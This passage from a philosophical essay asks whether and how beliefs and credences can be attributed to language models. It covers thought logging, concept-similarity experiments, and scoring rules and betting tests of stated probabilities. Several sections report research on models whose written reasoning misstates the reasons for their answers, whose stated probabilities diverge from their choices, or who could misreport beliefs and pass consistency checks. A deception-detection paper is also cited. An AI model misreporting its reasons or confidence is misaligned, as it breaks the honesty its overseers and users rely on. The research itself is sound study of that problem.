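Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to work from, while Lewis's has all the physical facts. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes computational interpretation as a successor to Lewis's project. The interpreter starts with a system's algorithm and computational states, together with the relevant facts about its surroundings, and works out its beliefs, desires and other attitudes. For a neural network, the computational facts include the structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Researchers with access to a model can have nearly all of these, whereas nobody could have all the physical facts about Karl, the person in Lewis's example.

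Chalmers sets a concrete goal called thought logging, in which a second system would take in these facts and list the model's attitudes as they change. A simple log for a chess player might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A fuller log would also record the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it. The log would have to be selective, because anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. Chalmers suggests logging only active judgements, or only the most significant attitudes.

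The log has to contain whole propositions and the model's attitudes towards them. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a model, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even with a complete proposition, such as "a war has begun", the model could believe it, want it to be true or merely be supposing it.

Existing tools provide parts of such a log. Probes can test for propositions chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders re-encode activations as a short list of active features, many of which correspond to concepts, but they don't generally show how the concepts combine. The step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before answering is already in sentences, but it often misstates the reasons for the answer and leaves some out.

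Even a complete record of the computation would not be enough to interpret a language model without a theory of what the computation's parts represent. Chalmers finds two main ideas in existing theories. One is that a state represents cats if it reliably occurs in response to cats (information). The other is that a state represents cats if it leads to behaviour directed at cats (use). Information works well for perception but less well for abstract matters such as democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open. Chalmers thinks a theory will probably need both, acknowledges that nobody has a complete one, and expects the project to take decades.

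Chalmers concedes that the psychology of AI systems may be quite unlike human psychology. But he expects them to obey some version of the principle that a system which wants something will do what it believes will bring it about, because this is part of what belief and desire are. Lewis's rationalization principle places a similar constraint on Karl's beliefs and desires. Chalmers keeps this constraint, which needs only rationality, and doesn't require the model to share human ways of learning or human values. He is also willing to replace "belief" with a more general notion that doesn't require a mind and would apply even to a thermostat, whereas Lewis wanted to keep scientific discoveries out of the theory that defines belief. Using the more general notion makes a log more feasible, but also harder to read. People draw many conclusions from "she believes it", and someone reading "judges,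 credence 0.8" in a log would have to find out which of those conclusions still follow.

The environment remains a difficulty because, on the most popular theories, it partly determines what a state represents. Identical computations could therefore have different contents if they were connected to different environments. Chalmers suggests that where the environment is unknown, an interpreter could often replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here". This would work for a robot, but for a chatbot "around here" raises the same problem as "near".

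### Whether common ancestry matters on Davidson's terms

Davidson's interpreter needs a subject who is largely rational, agrees with her about most basic matters and responds to the same things. The procedure sets no condition on the subject's ancestry. But Davidson did think that a subject's past matters, as his best-known thought experiment shows. Lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house and seems to greet his friends in English. Davidson denied that it means anything by its words or has any thoughts.

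Davidson denied that Swampman has thoughts because it never learned its words in circumstances that would give them a meaning, not because it has no ancestors. If that is the only problem, Swampman could presumably come to have thoughts by living among people and learning from them, though it would still have no ancestors. An LLM has a long history of learning from words that people used meaningfully, but for most of that history it had no objects in common with them. On Davidson's terms, the lack of shared objects is more serious than the lack of an evolutionary history.

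A representationalist, who thinks beliefs are internal states, can agree that ancestry is irrelevant to interpretation and still want to know whether a model has the right states. Ellis argues that Davidson assumes, without independent argument, that beliefs are something an interpreter could discover from outside.

Evolution still enters Davidson's account indirectly. The adult can identify the table as the common cause of the child's responses and her own only because both of them group tables together. If the child responded the same way to tables and to anything it saw on a Tuesday, the adult would find no common cause and could teach it nothing. People group things in similar ways largely because they evolved similar senses and brains. Davidson's method requires this similarity, whatever its source. An interpreter can take it for granted in another person but has to test for it in a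 language model, which might have acquired it from human text.

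## Whether human text gives models human concepts: the odd-one-out experiments

In Davidson's example, an adult can teach a child the word "table" only if the child already groups tables together. Psychologists test how people group things by showing them three objects and asking which is the odd one out, and researchers now give language models the same test. The results help assess the objection that models do share a background with people.

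The objection is that models can learn human culture from text. People learn what a wedding is, why people queue and which animals count as pets largely from other people's words, and none of it from their genes. A model learns from far more words than anyone could read. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) put GPT-3's training text at the equivalent of 20,000 years of human reading. They also describe the view that language serves a model as a surrogate "body". Its supporters compare models to people born blind, who never see colours but can represent them much as sighted people do. If the objection is right, models have acquired a good part of the shared human background, and people can rely on it when they interpret a model.

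### From choices to similarity

Suppose a person sees a tomato, some milk and a table, and picks the table as the odd one out, presumably because the tomato and the milk are both food. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which gives this example, points out that a different third object might separate the tomato from the milk. If wine replaces the table, the person may group the milk with the wine and pick the tomato as the odd one out.

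The similarity of two objects is the share of trials in which people keep them together:

similarity(tomato, milk) = trials in which the two stay together ÷ trials in which both appear

If tomato and milk are grouped together when the third item is a table, a lamp or a bicycle, but not when it is wine, their similarity is 3/4, or 0.75. Nobody has to rate similarity on a scale or explain what makes two things similar.

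The largest comparison of this kind is *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. It covers 1,854 everyday objects, which form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, and uses roughly 4.7 million of them, or 0.44%. The human answers came from an earlier project in which 12,340 online workers judged photographs. Du and colleagues gave the same triplets to GPT-3.5 as names and short descriptions, and to Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 as photographs.

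A statistical model then fills in the missing triplets. It gives each object a score of zero or more on a set of dimensions. To find how much two objects overlap, it multiplies their scores on each dimension and adds the results, written *x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ. The probability that someone keeps objects *i* and *j* together when the third object is *k* is:

exp(*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ) / [exp(*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ) + exp(*x*ᵢ·*x*ₖ) + exp(*x*ⱼ·*x*ₖ)]

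In an example with only two dimensions, food and drink, tomato is at (2, 0), milk and wine are at (1, 2) and table is at (0, 0). Tomato and milk overlap by 2 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2, and neither overlaps with table. The probability that tomato and milk stay together is e² / (e² + 1 + 1), or about 0.79. If wine replaces table, milk and wine overlap by 5, and the probability for tomato and milk drops to about 0.05.

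In the real procedure, the program learns the dimensions from the choices. It starts from random scores and adjusts them until they predict the choices well, with a penalty that pushes most scores to zero. Researchers then name each dimension by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

### Where people and models agreed

Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the 66 that earlier work had found in people, so the equal number is not a finding. Predictions had stopped improving at about 60 dimensions for people and both models. All three had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport, and 31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human one. Sorting objects by their scores on the dimensions put 83% in the right category, such as furniture, tools or clothing, for GPT-3.5, 78% for Gemini and 87% for people. Guessing would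 get about 10%.

The human dimensions also included red, white, black and tubular. GPT-3.5 had no similar dimensions, but it divided categories more finely, separating livestock from wild animals and frozen treats from hot drinks. In some triplets, people apparently chose by colour while GPT-3.5 chose by whether something was protective. Part of this difference comes from the test, because GPT-3.5 received a description of each type of object, which did not specify the colour of the one in the photograph. Du and colleagues found that descriptions of the actual pictures brought models closer to people. But Gemini was given the photographs and still had no dimension for red or black.

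Du and colleagues also report that the models' dimensions help predict brain activity in people looking at photographs. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the researchers scored the new photographs on those dimensions using features from another AI system, CLIP. Some of the match may therefore come from CLIP.

*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models than GPT-3.5, the image-reading Qwen3-VL family, on 453,642 human choices. Because people disagree with one another, even an ideal predictor would match only about 68.7% of these choices, while guessing would match 33.3%. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they matched 52 to 55%, a bit more than halfway from guessing to the ceiling. When they answered at once, they matched only 37 to 41%, and the largest model did worst. How closely the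 same model's groupings resemble people's can therefore depend heavily on whether it reasons first.

Training on human choices and the written reasons for them raised agreement to between 56 and 57% for all three sizes of model. Simply telling the smallest model which dimension had mattered most to people lowered its agreement from 53 to 49%. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that similarity judgments derived from a text-trained model's internal representations also fall short of the human ceiling.

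### The same categories with different centres

People see some members of a category as more typical than others. To most people, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested whether categories have this structure in more than 40 models. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments and examined the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model assigns to words.

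A standard program sorted the embeddings into clusters, and these matched human categories quite well, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Word2Vec and GloVe, much simpler systems from the early 2010s, did about as well as many modern models, so a system can apparently learn category boundaries just from which words appear near each other. Most text-generating models matched human judgments of typicality only weakly. If a model represented birds the way people do, "robin" should lie closer to "bird" than "penguin" does, but in most of these models closeness correlated with human ratings at less than 0.15.

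Shani and colleagues explain this as a difference in how people and models trade compression for meaning. They score a set of categories by adding two costs:

cost = complexity + distortion

Complexity is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about which item it is. If eight animals fall into two groups of four, learning an animal's group cuts the possibilities from eight to four, which is one bit. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group. The models' clusters had lower combined complexity and distortion than human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively and lose nuance, whereas people keep "inefficient" categories because these support flexible reasoning.

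That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The clustering program forms groups with small internal distances, which the distortion term rewards. Human categories did not develop to fit distances in a model's embeddings, so much of the models' advantage may come from how the score is defined.

The typicality result is harder to dismiss, though embeddings may understate what a model can do. Du and colleagues compared human similarity judgments with similarities taken from a model's choices and from its internal features. For one model that handles images, the choices had a correlation of 0.70 with human judgments and the features 0.42. For a text-only Llama model, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.49.

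If the difference in typicality is real, it matters for interpretation, because a model could agree with a person about which animals are birds and still draw different conclusions from the same sentence. Someone who hears that there is a bird in the garden expects something small that can fly away, because typical birds are like that, but a model with a different idea of a typical bird might not.

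### What text leaves out

Xu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models to rate about 4,400 words on scales that people had already used. Some scales, such as how exciting a word is, had no direct link to the senses. Others measured how much people experience a thing by smelling it, or through actions of the torso. The models' ratings agreed strongly with people's on most of the non-sensory scales, less on the sensory scales and generally least on the movement scales. GPT-4 did best. Its ratings matched an individual person's about as well as another person's did on all seven non-sensory scales, but on only four of the six sensory scales and two of the five movement scales. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on visual scales.

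Models therefore learn a good deal about human concepts from text, though less where the body is involved. But even the good results are limited by the method. In the instructions they print for one scale, Xu and colleagues ask the model how exciting "human beings think" each word is. An anthropologist who has read everything about a distant society could answer such questions about it very well without thinking as its members do. High agreement therefore shows that a model can predict human ratings, but it might use the concepts quite differently when nobody mentions human beings.

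Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found this kind of difference. They gave 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 293 abstract nouns such as "justice" and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. A person thinking of art might mention a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: sensations and movements, feelings and other inner states, social matters, and verbal associations. Models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did.

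They then checked whether the mix of properties varied from word to word as it did for people. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was about 0.97. Models resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and larger models were not reliably better. Yet when Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate words directly on scales such as emotion, taste and morality, the best correlation was 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89. Larger models did better on this task.

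The models evidently have information about how concepts relate to feelings, but when they answer freely, they don't use it as people do. Post-training could explain part of this gap, since a chatbot trained to be informative may treat the request as one for a definition. Even so, concepts that look human in one task may not look human in another. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) had already reported that people's concepts had much the same structure whether they listed features, compared three things or rated pairs, while the concepts of older models did not.

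It is also unclear which people a model should resemble, since cultures differ and the online workers in the odd-one-out experiments were English speakers. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) compared five models with speakers of English and Chinese on demonstratives, words like "this" and "that" whose use depends on where the speaker is. The models' answers differed from people's on most items in both languages. The exception was the simplest case, something close to the speaker from the speaker's own point of view. This narrow test doesn't establish which population models resemble most, but it suggests that a model can learn a language from text without acquiring the habits of the people who speak it.

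### What post-training may take away

Safety training, which follows pretraining, teaches language models to refuse harmful requests and often to deny being conscious. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, argue that it also moves models away from human beliefs and values. They studied three small, older models, one from the Llama family and two from the Gemma family. They altered the models' activations in two ways, by removing a pattern that accompanies refusals and by adding one that accompanies claims to be conscious. They then gave questionnaires to the altered and unaltered models and compared their answers with Americans' answers.

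One questionnaire asked how far various things have minds, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average ratings were:

| | People | Unaltered models | Refusal pattern removed | Consciousness pattern added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
| Other natural things | 2.36 | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 |
| Technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 |

The unaltered models rated animals well below the human average. On the other three rows they already matched people, and the alterations made them much less like people. The word "restores" in the paper's title therefore fits only part of the results.

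It fits better for the other questionnaire, which has 95 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average American leans towards believing in life after death (+0.61). The unaltered models' answers leaned strongly the other way (−0.73), and adding the consciousness pattern moved them to +0.53. Across the survey's five areas, including religion, values and hope, both alterations brought the spread of answers closer to the American one. A model that always gives the same answer scores badly on this measure, so some of the gain could come from answers becoming more varied, but the averages on items like the afterlife also moved.

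Kim and colleagues gave these questionnaires only to models that had already been post-trained, so they infer the effects of safety training from what happens when they counteract part of it. In the Llama model, they also compared activations before and after post-training. The patterns for consciousness and for attributing minds had shifted away from the pattern for refusing harmful requests and towards the one for complying with them. This supports their account but doesn't show that the model would have answered like an American before post-training. They also compared the models only with Americans, and the unaltered models' doubts about an afterlife might be unremarkable in a less religious country.

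The study measured answers to questionnaires, which leaves open whether the models believe those answers. But it makes the objection about culture harder to apply. Even if pretraining passes on a society's attitudes, a developer can change some of them afterwards, perhaps without intending to. An interpreter who knows what text a model was trained on still doesn't know which attitudes in that text remain in the assistant she is talking to.

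### Which likeness belief attribution needs

"Models have human concepts" could mean that their concepts are similar to ours, that they learned them in a similar way, or that they use them for similar purposes. The odd-one-out experiments test only whether the concepts are similar.

Attributing beliefs to a model requires its concepts to match ours, at least roughly, because an interpreter has to report the belief in her own words. If a model's "tomato" covered tomatoes and red billiard balls, it would be misleading to say the model believes that tomatoes are fruit. The concepts only have to match where a difference would affect the belief in question. Concepts of objects and their categories seem to match well enough that "it believes the table is furniture" raises little difficulty. "It believes the climb will make your legs ache" is more doubtful, because ratings of movement matched poorly.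 Even shared concepts don't guarantee shared beliefs. Two people with the same concept of a mushroom might make identical odd-one-out choices, while one believes that the mushroom in front of them is poisonous and the other believes it is safe to eat.

We can attribute beliefs to a subject who learned differently from us. People born blind learned most of what they know about colour from conversation, and we readily say they believe grass is green. But how a subject learned something affects which mistakes to expect, which is why Lewis included a subject's history of evidence in his principle of charity. A blind person and a model may both be wrong about which shades of red clash. An interpreter has met many people with gaps in their experience, so she can guess how the blind person will handle this gap, but she has little idea whether the model will express doubt or confidently make something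 up.

Purposes are more complicated. *LLMorphism* traces human language to bodies, needs, emotions, memories, social obligations and exposure to the consequences of what one says. A model has few of these, if any. But, as with Dennett's chess computer, an interpreter can attribute a concept to a system without them if she can identify some purpose and has evidence that the system uses the concept in pursuing it. If a coding agent distinguishes test files from source files and edits only the source files when told to leave the tests alone, it uses the distinction for a purpose she knows. A model that links "justice" with anger only when a questionnaire asks about emotion provides much less evidence of such use.

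The objection about culture is therefore partly right, and the premise "LLMs lack that background" is too strong. Human text gives models many of the concepts an interpreter needs to say what a model might believe, but it helps her much less in judging whether the model believes it. Even if a model was trained on a great deal of text about bluffing, she can't infer from that how often it bluffs.

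## Measuring degrees of belief with bets and scoring rules

People also bluff about how confident they are, and researchers can make bluffing expensive by attaching money to the answer. The simplest method is to offer a choice of bets. Suppose Alice can choose between a bet that pays a dollar if Burundi borders Rwanda and one that pays a dollar if Kenya does. If she chooses the Burundi bet, she presumably thinks Burundi is more likely to border Rwanda.

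That choice reveals only which claim she finds more probable. To get a number, researchers use a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and the outcome into a payment. The best known is the Brier score. In the version that Herrmann and Levinstein give, someone who reports a credence of *x* in a claim receives:

1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true, and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false

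Suppose Alice's real credence is *p*. Her expected payment is then:

*E*(*x*) = *p*[1 − (1 − *x*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *x*²]

Multiplying out gives 1 − *p* + 2*px* − *x*², which is the same as:

*E*(*x*) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*x* − *p*)²

Her report affects only the last term. That term is zero when *x* = *p*, and it costs her money whenever she reports anything else, so she does best by reporting what she really thinks. If her credence is 0.7, her options look like this:

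| Report | Payment if true | Payment if false | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| 0.7 | $0.91 | $0.51 | $0.79 |
| 0.9 | $0.99 | $0.19 | $0.75 |
| 1 | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.70 |

Without the squares, the rule would reward exaggeration. If it paid *x* dollars when the claim was true and 1 − *x* when it was false, Alice could expect 58 cents for honestly reporting 0.7 and 70 cents for claiming to be certain.

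All this assumes that Alice wants the money and cares only about the average amount. If each extra cent mattered less to her than the one before, she would accept a lower average payment in exchange for less risk. For example, if she valued money by its square root, her best report would be about 0.65. If for some reason she wanted to be paid as little as possible, she would report 0. Experimenters rarely worry about the last case because they know that nearly everyone prefers more money to less. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model can't receive a payment, and that it might not care about money even if it could.

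### Why a choice doesn't reveal a belief by itself

A man who leaves home with an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or he may expect sun and want shade. His choice fits both explanations, so it doesn't establish what he believes or what he wants.

We also need to know how much he wants to stay dry. Suppose that carrying the umbrella on a dry day annoys him by one unit, and getting soaked annoys him by *c* units. He should take the umbrella if his credence in rain is at least 1/(1 + *c*). This threshold is 0.1 if he hates getting wet (*c* = 9) and 0.5 if he barely minds (*c* = 1).

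Bryan Wilder, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre combination of beliefs and preferences. An interpreter therefore needs a standard for what a rational agent would believe and do. Observing many choices also helps. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions (for instance, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C), it acts as if it had a single set of credences and maximised expected utility. But the theorem assumes that a prize is worth the same to the agent whatever the state of the world. To find such prizes, an interpreter must already know something about what the agent wants.

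*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two helps to predict the third. Animals' main drives are feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating, so an interpreter can usually tell what an animal wants. If a hungry dog keeps returning to a closed cupboard, it probably believes there is food inside. Nobody has a comparable list of drives for language models, so the interpreter has only the model's action and must guess both the belief and the desire. Knowing that training selected the model for accurate prediction helps little, just as knowing that evolution selected dogs for leaving descendants wouldn't tell her what this dog wants from the cupboard.

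In conversation, a chatbot can act only by producing more sentences, so if two of them conflict, it isn't obvious which one expresses the belief. Bets have the same problem, because a chatbot that "stakes" $10 on rain has output a number, just as it does when it states a probability of rain.

### Asking, sampling and reading off probabilities

Researchers mostly measure a model's confidence with one of three methods instead of paying it. They ask the model how confident it is, ask it the same question many times and count the answers, or read the probability of a token such as "Yes". Keeling and Street's *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) assesses these methods using the question of whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

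A model asked for its confidence might output 75%. But software picks each token partly by chance, so another run might produce 90%, and Keeling and Street conclude that a single report can't directly indicate a credence. This objection seems minor, since people's reports also vary and a researcher can collect a hundred reports from the model. Their more troubling objection is that models learn to mimic human language by means quite unlike those behind human speech. A model could therefore output "75%" because a well-informed person would say that, without being in any state that the number measures.

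Counting answers has a different weakness. If a model names Fincher in 95 of 100 runs, researchers may infer a credence of about 0.95. But the count depends on a setting called temperature, which users can often change. The model computes a score *s* for each possible token, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(*s*/*T*) ÷ the sum of exp(*s*/*T*) over all tokens

Suppose the only possible answers are "Yes" and "No", and at a temperature *T* of 1 the probability of "Yes" is 0.75. At a temperature of 0.5 it rises to 0.9, and at 2 it falls to about 0.63. The model's weights don't change, so these probabilities can't all be its credence in "Yes". Software can also exclude unlikely tokens, which makes the answers look more consistent. Keeling and Street suggest keeping the temperature used in training, usually 1, and excluding nothing. They add that even then nobody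 has explained why the frequency of an answer should match a credence. In people it generally doesn't. Someone who is 70% sure that Fincher directed the film will say so every time she is asked.

Reading off the probability of "Yes" avoids the sampling, but tokens aren't propositions. "Sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the claim, so a researcher would have to add up the probabilities of all such tokens. Some probability will go to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so she would then have to divide by the total for affirmations and denials. "Probably" and "perhaps" are relevant too, but they neither affirm nor deny the claim. If "Yes" has a probability of 70% and "probably" has 12%, there is no obvious way to combine them into one credence. And all the figures may change if she asks "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" instead.

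Keeling and Street think that scientists who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally, because they want models to report their confidence honestly, which requires models to have some confidence to report. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that even if models have credences, the usual methods of measuring them may be so unreliable that most attributions of particular credences are false.

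They are cautious partly because they take a credence to be a real mental state that helps cause behaviour. Many economists instead treat a credence as a summary of an agent's choices. Experiments that compare a model's stated probabilities with its choices bear more directly on credences in the economists' sense.

### Whether stated probabilities match choices

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) reports the least encouraging results, from seven models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One experiment tested whether the models revised their probabilities correctly. The researchers gave a model part of a patient's medical record and derived its probability of diabetes from its token probabilities. They then revealed the rest of the record and derived the probability again. They also elicited how likely the new measurements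 would be if the patient had diabetes and if the patient didn't. By Bayes' rule, the first probability and these two likelihoods determine what the second probability should be. If the first was 0.4 and the new measurements are three times as likely with diabetes as without it, the odds rise from 2:3 to 2:1, and the second probability should be about 0.67.

The models missed the correct figure by the equivalent of roughly 24 percentage points for the most consistent model and 50 for the least. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability also predicted the actual diagnosis less accurately than the first, although it was based on more information.

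Pal and colleagues then elicited probabilities for open questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and asked the models to bet at the market's odds. A model that puts an event at 60% when the market puts it at 40% should bet that it will happen. Each model bet at most 79% of the time on the side its stated probability favoured, and the GPT models did so less than half the time. Yet each model mostly bet the same way under two different instructions about how to value winnings, so something stable other than its stated probability was guiding its bets.

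The models stated their own odds first. They then saw the market's odds in a prompt that described the market as fair, so they may sometimes have deferred to it. But a bettor who deferred would be indifferent between the two sides, and it is hard to see why such a bettor would be wrong more than half the time.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models bet on their own success at programming tasks. They offered each model a series of nine contracts, each with a $1 reward for success and a $1 penalty for failure. Before each decision, the model estimated its chance of success, *p*. Accepting earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 dollars on average, so a model that maximizes its expected earnings should accept when *p* is above 0.5. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them.

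Every model was overconfident, but given their inflated estimates, the models chose roughly as a rational agent would. After failures, GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost no profit, whereas Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half, and its profits rose. Sonnet's stated chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate did, so Barkan and colleagues infer that it was averse to risk and required much better than even odds to accept a contract.

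That inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the stated estimate is the belief and attributes any behavior the estimate doesn't explain to desire. Sonnet might instead have become appropriately doubtful about its abilities while still giving optimistic estimates. As in the umbrella example, the contract results fit both explanations. The contracts also involved no real money, only dollar amounts described in the prompt.

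One way round the problem is to look for patterns that any reasonably rational agent would produce, whatever its preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) identify two in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. First, a model's choices shouldn't reflect information about the outcome that its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose a model puts two patients' risk of heart disease at 30% but diagnoses only the first. If, across many such pairs, the diagnosed patients are ill more often, the model fails this test. Second, as the stated probability of illness rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that make more sense for a sick patient. Both tests assume that the value of an action depends only on whether the patient is ill, but they don't assume any particular preferences.

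The researchers tried this with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, on four kinds of diagnosis. They elicited probabilities and decisions in separate contexts so that neither could influence the other. This is hard to do with a person, who remembers the earlier question. In all 16 combinations of model and diagnosis, the choices contained information that the stated probabilities lacked. The amount was fairly small for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, where adding the model's choice to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5 or 6% on average, compared with 15% for Llama. Choices clearly moved in the right direction in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly violated the pattern in only one.

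The same study includes something close to a scoring rule for models. In one version of the prompt, the researchers stated that the model would be scored by squared error, the quantity behind the Brier payment. GPT-5's and DeepSeek R1's stated probabilities changed about as little as they did when the researchers repeated the original question. If a person's answers stayed the same when money was at stake, we might conclude that she had already been honest. A model's answers might stay the same for that reason, or because the score gives it no incentive to be honest.

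Passing these tests wouldn't prove that a model holds the credence it reports. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

### One number behind many answers

We attribute beliefs to people even though their beliefs are somewhat incoherent too. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* therefore asks whether one underlying number can account for most of what a model does in a given case. The study used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, the researchers gave the model 16 prompts. Some asked how likely the event was, as a number or on a scale, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out.

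A statistical model then inferred a hidden degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable language models, the predictions put answers in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement. Weaker language models were much less predictable. For the best models, a single stated probability also predicted over 90% as well as all the other answers together, so the simplest of the three methods that Keeling and Street criticise is quite informative.

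The prompts also presented the same decision in different ways. A model might be told to act if the probability exceeded one third, told that missing the event was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that gained two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. These versions are equivalent for anyone who only wants the best average result. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to take the bet than to act in the other versions. These differences were mostly absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model tested.

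However, the hidden number depended partly on the model's reasoning in each run, so it was not a fixed property of the weights. The researchers had two models reason about a case several times and sampled several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. This fits Chalmers's view that each conversation has its own quasi-beliefs. It also makes counts of answers across repeated runs harder to interpret. If a model answers "Yes" in 60 runs out of 100, it could be moderately confident in all 100, or convinced in 60 and unconvinced in 40.

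*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, October 2026) found that six small models still did badly at matching their decisions to their stated probabilities. In one case, a student might drop out of university. In one version of it, unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so a model should offer support if it puts the risk at about 9% (100/1,100) or higher. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same response. Mentioning costs also shifted their probabilities by about 0.16 to 0.24 more than chance variation would explain, although the evidence about the student was the same.

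The researchers then trained each model on its own earlier probabilities, paired with the decisions that followed from them. Contradictions became less common in every model, including on subjects the training hadn't covered, and probabilities became much more stable. The models still made many errors when the costs were described in unfamiliar ways.

This is an improvement for someone relying on a model's advice. It is harder to assess as evidence of belief, because the researchers trained the models to make decisions that matched their stated probabilities. An interpretationist might not object, since people also learn consistency, and the models applied it to new subjects. But finding that a model's words and choices agree is less impressive when a developer can train that agreement directly.

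### What a model wants

In most of these experiments, the prompt supplied the missing desire by stating the costs, the payoffs or the rule to follow, just as the rules of chess supplied a goal for Dennett's computer. The method measures beliefs only if the model adopts the stated goal, and the equivalent bets and costs partly test whether it does.

Other researchers try to measure models' own preferences. Yamin and colleagues cite work by Mantas Mazeika and others that elicits whole systems of preferences from models, and attempts to infer from a model's choices how it weighs different kinds of error. They report that the strongest models are imperfect but fairly coherent decision-makers, though their implied preferences can diverge from what they do. A model may also give reasons that had little to do with its choice. To study this, *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman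 and Toni, 2026) has models choose between two profiles with graded attributes and name the attribute that mattered most. If a model named price every time but consistently chose the more durable product, an interpreter would have reason to trust the choices over the explanation.

Stable preferences would make beliefs easier to measure, since they would supply the second part of the triad. But methods for finding preferences usually have to start from some beliefs. Barkan and colleagues could calculate Sonnet's aversion to risk only by assuming that it believed the chances of success it stated.

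### Agents that work for hours

In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein also objected to using bets and scoring rules because models took too few actions. That objection no longer applies to agents that work on a programming task for hours. These agents decide what to read, what to test and when to stop, and these actions can contradict what they output about their progress.

Such choices can even put limits on a credence. Suppose an agent has written a repair and can run a slow test before submitting it. Its instructions set a penalty of 1 for running the test and 20 for submitting a faulty repair. If its credence that the repair works is *p*, the test is worth running when 20(1 − *p*) is greater than 1, or *p* is below 0.95. So an agent that runs the test is probably less than 95% confident, whatever it has told the user, though it might also run tests out of habit. An experimenter could check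 by raising the penalty for running the test and seeing whether the agent starts to skip it when the repair is simple.

More behaviour doesn't always make interpretation easier. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* recommends studying agents because they provide more behaviour to interpret, but warns that realistic tasks also allow many more explanations of what an agent does, including simple learned reflexes. Agents also don't necessarily get better at judging their own chances as they work. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every step of long programming tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only four of the ten models were significantly better at the end than at the start at telling which tasks they would complete. An observer couldn't have corrected for this by watching whether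 the agents gave up, because they had nothing to gain by doing so.

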